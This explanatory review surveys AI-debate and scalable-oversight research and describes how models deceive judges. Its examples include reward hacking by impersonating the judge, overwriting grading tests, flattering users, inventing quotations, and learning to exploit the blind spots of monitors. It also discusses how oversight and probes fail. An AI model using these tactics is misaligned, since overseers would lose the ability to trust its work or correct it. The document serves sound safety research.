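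The group hired five judges who had all worked on an earlier debate experiment. In each pilot, every judge decided two debates and two consultancies, drawn from the same four questions.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | HumanEval (easier) | APPS, interview level (harder) |
| Model that argued | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Correct after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
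| Correct after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Consultancy served as both a comparison and a check on the experiment. The group wanted to imitate a future system that can exploit a person's ignorance, so a consultant defending the false answer should often have fooled a non-programmer, but it almost never did. In one question, a function counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world", so the correct output was 0. A GPT-4 Turbo consultant defending 1 told the judge that the function applied an "abstract evaluative condition" and a "metaphorical analysis" of sentence beginnings. The judge kept asking for a concrete justification, got none, and chose 0. In one debate, a model argued for its opponent's answer by mistake. Another judge did the computation by hand.

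The second pilot used harder questions to try to fix this, but Claude 3 Opus refused to help whenever its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. The group removed those instructions. On easy questions, where the model was confident of the answer, it still often refused or switched to the correct side. On hard questions it was more willing to argue for the false answer, but the model on the correct side also made more mistakes.

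The group gave the dishonest model a record of the code's execution, with values altered to support the false output, but this helped only a little. One consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5 and would not explain why.

The pilots were tiny, and the second provided even less evidence about deception than its ten consultancies suggest. Judges gave the correct answer a higher average probability when the consultant was dishonest (87.5%) than when it was honest (65.6%). The overall average was 70%, which implies that only two of the ten consultants were dishonest.

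The group dropped the project in that form. The postmortem's author did not count it as a negative result for debate, because the high accuracy in consultancy meant the setting was not valid. A valid test would need a "helpful-only" model, one that has not been trained to avoid lying. The author thought AI companies might already have such models, but a university group would have to make one, perhaps by further training Meta's open model Llama 3 70B. A reader suggested switching off the open model's tendency to refuse. Another replied that the model would also have to debate well, and the author agreed that this was the purpose of the extra training.

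Judges hardly used the search box. This mattered because a skilled liar could invent a false but consistent account of how Python works, which someone who knows no Python could expose only by looking things up. Some judges searched for the name of a variable from the function, not realising it was an arbitrary label.

### Training a model to win debates

The group also tried to get more skilful debaters by training them. Samuel Arnesen, Rein and Michael used open models and published their code. In an interim report, the NYU Alignment Research Group said it hoped this would support oversight research outside the major labs.

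At first, two open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, were long-winded and vague, and often opened with phrases like "Good morning, judge". After training on 102 transcripts of the group's human debates, they were briefer and more combative, and used more evidence and slang. In these trials, where each side gave one speech, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were better. But the judge also became more accurate as models that argued without an opponent improved, so the trials gave no evidence that debate itself was responsible.

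*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes the main experiment. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B that another company had modified to read long texts, since the QuALITY stories can run to over 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and the original model could read only about 8,000. They first trained it to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then had it learn by debating copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge.

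Each side gave two speeches, and the researchers picked one side to learn from. Whenever that side spoke, they generated two alternative speeches and continued the debate from both, so each debate branched into four endings. At each ending, the judge gave its confidence in that side's answer, and a speech's reward *r* was the average confidence over the endings that followed it. Each branching debate gave three comparisons between speeches, one between the two openings and two between the pairs of second speeches that followed them. With 1,252 questions and two branching debates per question, each round of training added 7,512 comparisons.

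The researchers then adapted a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two responses. The standard version only records which response won. Their version also uses the size of the win, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer speech *y*₀ to speech *y*₁:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[r(y_0) - r(y_1)]\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ was set at 7 for debate. The model's actual preference depends on how far training has changed the probability of each speech, compared with the model before this stage:

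$$Q = \sigma\big(\beta\,[c(y_0) - c(y_1)]\big)$$

Here *c*(*y*) is the natural logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of speech *y*. Training moves *Q* towards the target, with β set to 0.5. Suppose one opening leads to an average confidence of 0.70 and the alternative to 0.50. The target is then σ(1.4), or about 0.80, and a model that matched it would have multiplied the odds of the better opening over the worse one by about 16. If the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, it would have multiplied them by only 1.3. A small extra term in the objective directly raised the probability of the better speech. The researchers ran two rounds of training and used the improved model to generate new debates for the second.

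The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without that training, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were arguing for the correct answer. Using that version would have made consultancy look worse than it is. The debaters' reward was the judge's confidence, so this stage of their training did not use the correct answers.

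### Better debaters, but little sign of rebuttal

On 433 new questions from the hard part of QuALITY, the trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before self-play. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them in 50% of sessions, up from 36% before training, but was no more accurate.

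To find out why debate did better, the researchers tested two stronger forms of consultancy. In "ensembled" consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two verdicts. In "double" consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together. Neither consultant sees what the other has written.

| What the judge reads | Average judge accuracy |
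|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer, without any replies, therefore accounts for seven of the nine points between one consultant and a debate. Part of debate's lead over a single consultant in the 2023 result may also have come from just hearing both sides. The 2018 proposal relied on debaters exposing each other's errors, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that the judge used the rebuttals. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found something similar on code and logic puzzles, with untrained debaters and a judge who could see the whole problem. A critic's first statement gave almost all the benefit, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

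An opponent may still matter during training by changing which habits are rewarded. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before self-play. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated material from its first. The researchers also showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o judge. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with the new one (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. A judge is probably more likely to accept unsupported claims when there is no better-supported speech to compare them with.

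This was still an easy case for oversight in one important respect, because the judge was a much more capable model than the debaters, which knew more only because they could read the story. The group noted in its interim report that weaker judges had done little better than chance in related work, and that it had seen no evidence of a weaker model overseeing a stronger one through debate. The main experiment also did not test whether debate training makes a model's own answers more truthful, since the researchers told each debater which answer to defend.

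The funders of the 2023 debates also supported this work. OpenAI gave credits for using its models, and the judge depended on the company's paid training service.

### Where Rein and Michael went next

Rein, who led GPQA as a tool for oversight, moved to METR, a nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded to measure what AI systems can do. Episode 47 of the research podcast AXRP (2026) introduces Rein as a METR researcher who works on evaluating AI agents. Rein also co-wrote METR's work on the length of tasks that AI can complete, so Rein now mainly measures capabilities.

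Michael remained interested in oversight but came to emphasise the problems debate would leave unsolved. In "Empirical Progress on Debate", given soon after the training results came out, Michael said that models were not very good at judging or debating, and that making debate competitive would probably take the kind of investment companies had put into RLHF. Michael also disagreed that a truthful model would solve alignment by letting people simply ask it what to do, since people can ask for something other than what they want, and might want something different after more thought. Michael proposed experiments in which an AI helps a naive user work out and state their aims, with safeguards against manipulation.

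### Later attempts to train debaters

By 2026, other groups had begun studying whether debate training improves a model's own answers, a question the NYU experiment left open. They generally used a different format, in which one model, the solver, answers a problem and another, the critic, argues about whether the answer is right.

Lennie Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) reports that the solver became more accurate during training. It did better than a solver trained without a critic, but not as well as one trained directly on the answer key.

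The critic learned to attack every solution. It used emotive language to call correct solutions incomplete or inadequate, and the judge increasingly rejected them. In a longer version, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then denounced it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver kept improving anyway, perhaps because a good solution was still its best chance of winning. The researchers urged caution because the curves came from a single training run and because they had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the alternative.

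Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) tests whether training the critic is worthwhile. Because training is expensive, the team imitated its effects by generating many responses and favouring those that the judge scored highest. In some settings, choosing the solver's most convincing answers lowered accuracy because wrong answers had persuaded the judge. Adding a critic generally helped, but also choosing the strongest critiques made almost no difference. The main tests used only 28 questions and the debaters had no hidden reasoning, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

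Google DeepMind got a different answer in a much larger experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. They studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

The solver trained without a critic began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, the solver stayed close to its best accuracy, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain,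 because on a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training before the reward hacking began.

In preliminary trials, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic was essential. The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment suggested that a stronger critic might matter only once the solver has learned to beat the fixed one, and its method may not have pushed the solver that far. In one of the DeepMind tests, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Letting the solver rebut the critic then kept the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate.

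Debate training succeeded here only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Caps of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but a critic with so little space may not be able to explain a subtle error. Even under the cap, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and with the weakened judge it invented quotations from the solver's work. Kenton and colleagues think current models trained to debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

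## Fellowship projects and the test of more persuasive debaters

New York University's 2023 study suggested that judges become more accurate with better debaters and less accurate with better consultants, but it compared only people and GPT-4. In early 2024, Akbir Khan, a doctoral student at University College London, led a team that tested the idea with language models of many strengths. Khan's two main collaborators were fellows of MATS, a programme that pays people to spend a few months on AI safety research under an experienced mentor.

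### How a research fellowship works

MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, is a nonprofit that works mainly in Berkeley and London. Applicants for its January 2027 round filled in a form and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced and wanted to do experimental work then took one or two longer assessments and ranked the "streams" (research agendas with one or more mentors) they hoped to join. Mentors ranked the applicants, often after interviews or trial tasks, and MATS used both sets of rankings to decide its offers.

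The round lasts 12 weeks, and its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and provides up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and MATS reports that about 75% continue.

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. Its *Summer 2026* page gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the most so far. About 2,200 people applied for that round, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of several years of admissions data. It also found that a coding test used in earlier rounds predicted who got a place but not how highly mentors later rated them. All the application data together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the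 round. With about 18 applicants for each place, MATS probably turns away many people who would have done just as well.

Most of MATS's money seems to come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The funder's *MATS Research* page lists two grants, totaling $3,382,029, for the sixth and seventh rounds. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, described the program as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

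The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) asks for less commitment. Participants work part-time and remotely for three months, and mentors can give as little as two hours a week. SPAR expected to take more than 200 people for its autumn 2025 round, which offered over 80 projects. By spring 2026, its *Research Projects* listed 137. In one on scalable oversight, Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind planned to study how people and AI together could identify harmful conversations better than either could alone.

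### Making debaters more persuasive without retraining them

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the NYU set-up of a hidden science fiction story and two possible answers. MATS's page for the paper lists John Hughes and Dan Valentine as fellows. Hughes ran the experiments with model judges, and Valentine ran those with people.

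Each debate had three rounds, in which both debaters wrote up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so the judge read the same amount either way. As at NYU, software marked genuine quotations, and the judge was told to trust no other quotations. Because models tend to favour an answer based on whether it comes first or second, a model judge read every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

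The team made its debaters more persuasive in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, a debater writes N versions of its next argument and a second model, GPT-4 Turbo, picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. GPT-4 Turbo could stand in for the judge because it had not read the story either. In critique and refinement, which worked less well, another model writes several criticisms of a draft, GPT-4 Turbo picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. Both methods leave the debater model itself unchanged, so a small team can use them through a paid interface, but they push a model toward winning less strongly than training it to win would.

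To rate persuasiveness, the team held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of sampling and rewriting. A debater's win rate was the share of questions on which the judge chose its answer, averaged over matches in which it defended each of the two answers. The team converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win this share of their matches:

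$$\bar{\omega}_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a predicted win rate of 50%, and a lead of 100 points raises it to 64%. These ratings don't require an answer key, so an overseer could measure persuasiveness even on questions that nobody can answer. The team then used the key to give each debater two more ratings, one for matches where it argued for the correct answer and one for matches where it argued for the false answer.

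### Better debaters helped judges and better consultants misled them

The main comparison used GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters and the consultant, with the best of 16 arguments chosen each time.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | not tested |

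When a model debates a copy of itself, extra persuasiveness helps both sides, so the judge becomes more accurate only if it helps the honest copy more. In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer than for the false one, and the gap was larger for those with higher overall ratings. By the formula above, a gap of 200 points means the judge picks the correct answer 76% of the time. The team then had each debater debate a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

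As consultants became more persuasive, by contrast, the judge agreed with them more often and was right less often. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending false ones, so selection had more room to improve the false arguments. In a debate, the opponent can answer those arguments.

For the human trials, the team recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21. It selected them without using the answer key, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. They made 953 judgments in the final test. Debate beat consultancy when judges only read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could question the models after each round (*p* = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate, although NYU's pilots had suggested that it would.

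The judges' confidence was also a better indicator of their accuracy than it had been at NYU. With finished debates, they were at least 75% sure on about 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Most of the remaining errors in debates came from the honest side choosing poor quotations, much as they had when people debated.

The result supports the trend NYU had proposed and comes from far more kinds of debater. But the paper's title sounds like a general rule, and the evidence comes from stories the judge could not read. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a debater could invent a different plot if there were no verified quotations to contend with. They had also tried debate on a few tasks with no hidden text, where it did no better than having the judge answer alone.

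### Google DeepMind's nine tasks

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, investigated that weakness on a much larger scale, using nine sets of questions and about five million model responses. Three sets had a text that only the debaters could read. Five had no hidden text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, so a judge could be at a disadvantage only by knowing less or reasoning less well than the debaters. The ninth used images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

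Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a consultant with an assigned answer is probably easy to beat. Comparing debate with giving the judge no help is a harder test. When the text was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than with no help, but every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

On the five sets with no hidden text, the outcome depended on the judge:

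| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | more accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | less accurate |

The two middle rows matter most for oversight because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and a judge identical to the debaters has no capability gap to close. For the judges in those two rows, debate helped slightly or not at all. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference.

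Persuasiveness also mattered less than in the earlier study. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not noticeably improve the judge's accuracy. Stronger debating models helped a little when the judge could not see the text. On the other tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judge's scores both varied less. A judge who can see the whole problem may ignore the debaters and solve it alone, but one who can't read the story depends on them for every fact. Khan's main finding may therefore be due in large part to hiding the story from the judge.

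The DeepMind group also tested a more realistic form of consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden texts, 84% of those without and 71% of those with images. The judge found it equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. In the matching form of debate, one side defends the answer it chooses and an opponent argues for the other. The judge caught far more of the model's mistakes than in consultancy, but also rejected more of its correct answers.

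On the hidden-text questions, this second disadvantage was larger, and judges were more accurate overall with the consultant. A judge who agreed with everything the consultant said would have been right 88% of the time. But such a judge is useless for training because it rewards the model's errors as readily as its correct answers, so a method with lower judge accuracy can still give a better training signal.

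Kenton and colleagues called their results weakly promising. They suspected that their judges, all of them models, were at a disadvantage in debates because developers train models to answer questions, not to weigh two opposing cases. They did not test human judges, who had been more accurate than models in Khan's trials.

### A replication for $60

Khan's team published its code, which made the hidden-story result cheap to check. Fleming reran the experiment in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a project for an introductory course on AI alignment. GPT-4 Turbo played every role on 40 questions. The run took about four hours and cost around $60.

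The judge answered 16 questions correctly with no help, 33 after a debate and 34 after reading the story. When it could question the debaters, it got 30 right. With a consultant, it got 39 right when the consultant had the correct answer and 13 when the consultant had the false one, an average of 65%. (Fleming reports 57.5%, which does not match those two figures.)

With so few questions, the 83% for debate has a margin of error of about 12 points, which still leaves a clear benefit over no help. However, Fleming used the debaters' first drafts, with no best-of-N selection, so the run did not test whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. It also reused the original code and the same collection of stories, so it could not have revealed a flaw in either.

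### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

Julian Michael of the NYU group later mentored a MATS project on a different weakness of these experiments. A test of oversight may succeed only because the model never tries hard to cheat. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025), Yoav, Juan V and colleagues therefore gave a model extra reward for fooling its overseer. If the model still did good work, the oversight method was probably robust.

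The team used a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The model receives six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A simple program then picks the words closest in meaning to the clue, one at a time, and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it picks before that. They trained Llama 2 7B to give clues, using rewards from a simulated overseer that estimates this score.

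Each overseer was a short program with a different fault. The lazy one skipped two of the good words, so it missed some of the merits of a clue. The negligent one skipped two of the bad words, so it missed some of the dangers. The biased one checked every word but treated two of the bad words as half as close to the clue as they really were.

The team compared three methods of oversight:

- **Direct scoring:** the overseer checks the words itself.
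- **Consultancy:** the model lists the good words it is aiming at, and the overseer checks only those against the bad words. This makes up for laziness. The model defends its own clue here, not an assigned answer.
- **Critiques:** a second model names bad words that it thinks the guesser will pick too early, and the overseer checks only those objections. This makes up for both laziness and negligence.

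The extra reward depended on how much higher the faulty overseer scored a clue than a faultless one would have. When the two agreed, the reward did not change. The table gives the true score over 4,096 games.

| Method and overseer | No reward for cheating | Reward for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring, no fault | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Direct scoring, negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Direct scoring, biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
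| Consultancy, negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Consultancy, biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques, negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critiques, biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The second row shows why the extra reward is useful. With that reward, the true score fell by more than a third, but the negligent overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so anyone watching only the estimate would have noticed very little of the decline.

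Critiques almost removed the problem for the negligent overseer, but Yoav and colleagues note that their code guaranteed part of this result, since an overseer that checks only critiques never has to do the search it does badly. The result for bias is more informative. None of the methods corrected it, because the overseer still made the final comparison with the same distorted judgment. In the team's example of draft legislation, an AI can read every clause and predict its effects, but it can't easily correct an overseer who is attached to a bad provision.

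The game also didn't allow the quibbling that Google DeepMind later saw in trained critics. As a reader commented, a critique in this game can never be too good, because the strongest objection is always the bad word that is actually closest to the clue.

The trained model may not have cheated as well as it could have. The team also tried a simple search that drew clues at random and kept the one with the highest reward. With critiques and the biased overseer, the reward for cheating lowered the search's true score from 2.25 to 1.16 and the trained model's from 2.60 to 2.40. The team thought the search might be exploiting noise in the guessing program. Even so, the search's larger drop is a reason not to treat the trained model's good behaviour as proof that the method is safe.

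### From word games to programming

Later projects have studied cheating on more realistic tasks. Aria Wong, another MATS fellow, worked with Engels and Nanda on two training environments for the small open model Qwen3-4B. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that grade its code. In the other, it earns part of its reward by flattering the user in a medical conversation. They used both to compare ways to discourage reward hacking, including penalties for attempts that a monitor detects. *Steering RL Training* explains that such environments are appealing because many earlier studies had told or trained the model to cheat, while real models often find a loophole without being pushed to.

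*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested ways to catch cheating after the fact. Gabor was at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Lynch and Rosenfeld were at MIT. The researchers gave coding agents problems that the agents could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test file. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and tests hidden from the agent added very little.

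A monitor that spots cheating in finished work may still fail when a model trains against it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares real monitors with simulated ones whose mistakes are random. The researchers simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels for whether reward hacking had occurred. The 90% and 70% monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors whose initial accuracy was equal or higher.

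A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25, even though only about 35% of honest attempts solved the problem. A real monitor tends to repeat the same mistakes, so training can teach the model to produce what the monitor misses. Khan and Kenton both measured how often a judge was right about debaters that had not trained against it. The monitor experiment suggests that this accuracy is a poor predictor of how accurate the judge would be if debaters did train against it.

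### What a few months can buy

Fellowships have made it much easier to start work in this field. MATS counts more than 215 publications in four years and says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, though it has no obvious way to tell how many would have done so anyway. In its alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and 72% picked mentorship as the most valuable element. Since fellows value MATS mainly for its mentors, more money alone would not let it grow without losing quality.

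Twelve weeks is short for an experiment on oversight. Khan's human trials took nine weeks, five to practise and refine the design and four for the final test, and the judges spent over a thousand hours on them. MATS paid Hughes and Valentine for only part of the project, and other support came from a British research council, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR AI, among others. The Codenames project also needed a separate grant from EA Funds, and even then performance still seemed to be improving when its training runs ended. Fellowships may favour questions that a small team can answer with a cheap model and a ready-made dataset, which helps explain why so much of the early evidence on debate comes from the same few hundred stories.

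Khan's paper had ten authors, four of whom worked at Anthropic, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave the team access to their models. Company mentors who choose the projects and fellows also influence which questions outsiders study. There is little sign that this influence distorted the findings on debate. The evidence least favorable to debate came from Google DeepMind, even though it had its own interest in the method, and anyone could check the fellows' result for $60.

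The available models were a firmer constraint. Khan and colleagues warned that RLHF had made all their models inclined to be honest, and that debate might work less well with a model that lies readily. They tried a version of GPT-4 without that training, but it could not follow the rules of the debate, and no company was offering outsiders a helpful-only model. Fleming hoped to use an untuned version of Llama instead, but could not get the modified code to work before the course ended.

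## University and independent tests of when oversight fails

From 2024, university groups also measured how oversight fails. They studied raters who accept convincing mistakes, judges much weaker than the debaters, judges that make the same errors as the model they assess, and judges who already hold an opinion. Some researchers questioned whether judge accuracy is a good measure, because a judge can reach the right verdict in a way that would be useless for training a model.

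### Raters who accept wrong answers

If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, RLHF should make a model's mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The team came from Tsinghua University, the University of California, Berkeley, New York University, George Washington University and Anthropic.

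The researchers trained one small open model to answer QuALITY questions about stories and another to solve programming problems. People then checked answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers checked the story answers, with three minutes for each and the text in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students checked the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves.

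For the stories, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about such stories and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. In a pilot, people had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests.

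| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

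Raters approved more answers after training, although the models were barely more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed doesn't explain the rise. With the first reward model, the raters did worse than random guessing.

Carelessness does not explain the change, since raters used their full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds versus 540). Most raters got worse, including nine of the ten programmers. When the team rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

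The trained story model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so raters relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

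Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since cast serious doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a large part of the findings. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of the examples, the model lacked the information to work out the answer and could get a better rating only by sounding more convincing.

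Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story experiment that used Chatbot Arena preferences. With a newer model and a more realistic set-up, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though the model learned little. Once they had fixed the bugs as well, RLHF appeared to make the model much more accurate. They also criticised the other two settings but did not rerun them, so nobody has yet shown whether the programming result holds. They do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

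The faults they describe are in the training, so the ratings are probably sound, and people really did accept more wrong answers from these models. But results from a model that can't learn the task are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment is better evidence that training against a fallible judge can backfire. In it, a solver's accuracy at mathematics fell as its rewards rose, although the judge was a model, not a person.

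Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. An earlier probe had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs. A similar probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss mistakes that a model has merely learned to make convincing.

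### Judges weaker than the debaters

Khan's team had rated debaters with the Elo system from chess. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT rated the overseers too. They gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as the model being overseen. They then used the same formula as Khan's team to calculate an overseer's chance of success from the difference between its overseer rating and the other model's rating as the one being overseen. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge, who succeeds by choosing the correct answer.

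The team then asked how these ratings depend on a model's general ability *g*, for which they used its Chatbot Arena rating. They proposed a line with a flat stretch at each end:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below *g*₁ is too weak to play the game at all. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Extra ability above *g*₂ no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. This pattern fitted a simple counting game reasonably well, with some deviations among the weaker models. For debate, the researchers used whichever parts of the curve the data supported.

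The researchers tested 13 models in three-round debates, using 20 questions from each of four collections. On TruthfulQA, which is designed to catch models that repeat common falsehoods, judges with higher general ratings did better, but the debaters' general ability made almost no difference. The results were similar on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles. On a set of yes-or-no questions, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ability mattered much. Khan's judges, by contrast, had benefited from more persuasive debaters, but such an effect would be hard to detect with 20 questions per collection.

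Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the judge's chance of success with a much larger gap between judge and debaters. They chose a gap of 400 points of general rating, at which the stronger player in chess should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated that the judge would succeed 51.7% of the time. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so the debate would barely help.

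The estimate is also an extrapolation. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no judge in the experiment faced debaters more than 274 points stronger. The researchers had to assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data. They also assumed that the two debaters really oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

The 51.7% figure already allows for help from intermediate models. In this arrangement, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

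Suppose the gap in general ability is 400 points, and each point adds one point of skill in both roles. If the game favours neither role, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two equal steps raises each step's chance of success to 24%, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a third step lowers this to 56%. A chain of overseers therefore helps only if the method of oversight gives the weaker model an advantage.

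The US National Science Foundation funded the work.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Two models with the same ability rating may get different questions wrong, which matters because a judge is more likely to catch a model's errors if it doesn't make them itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. Most of the team worked at research institutes in Tübingen, Germany, or at IIIT Hyderabad in India.

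Counting how often two models agree is misleading, since accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. The new measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

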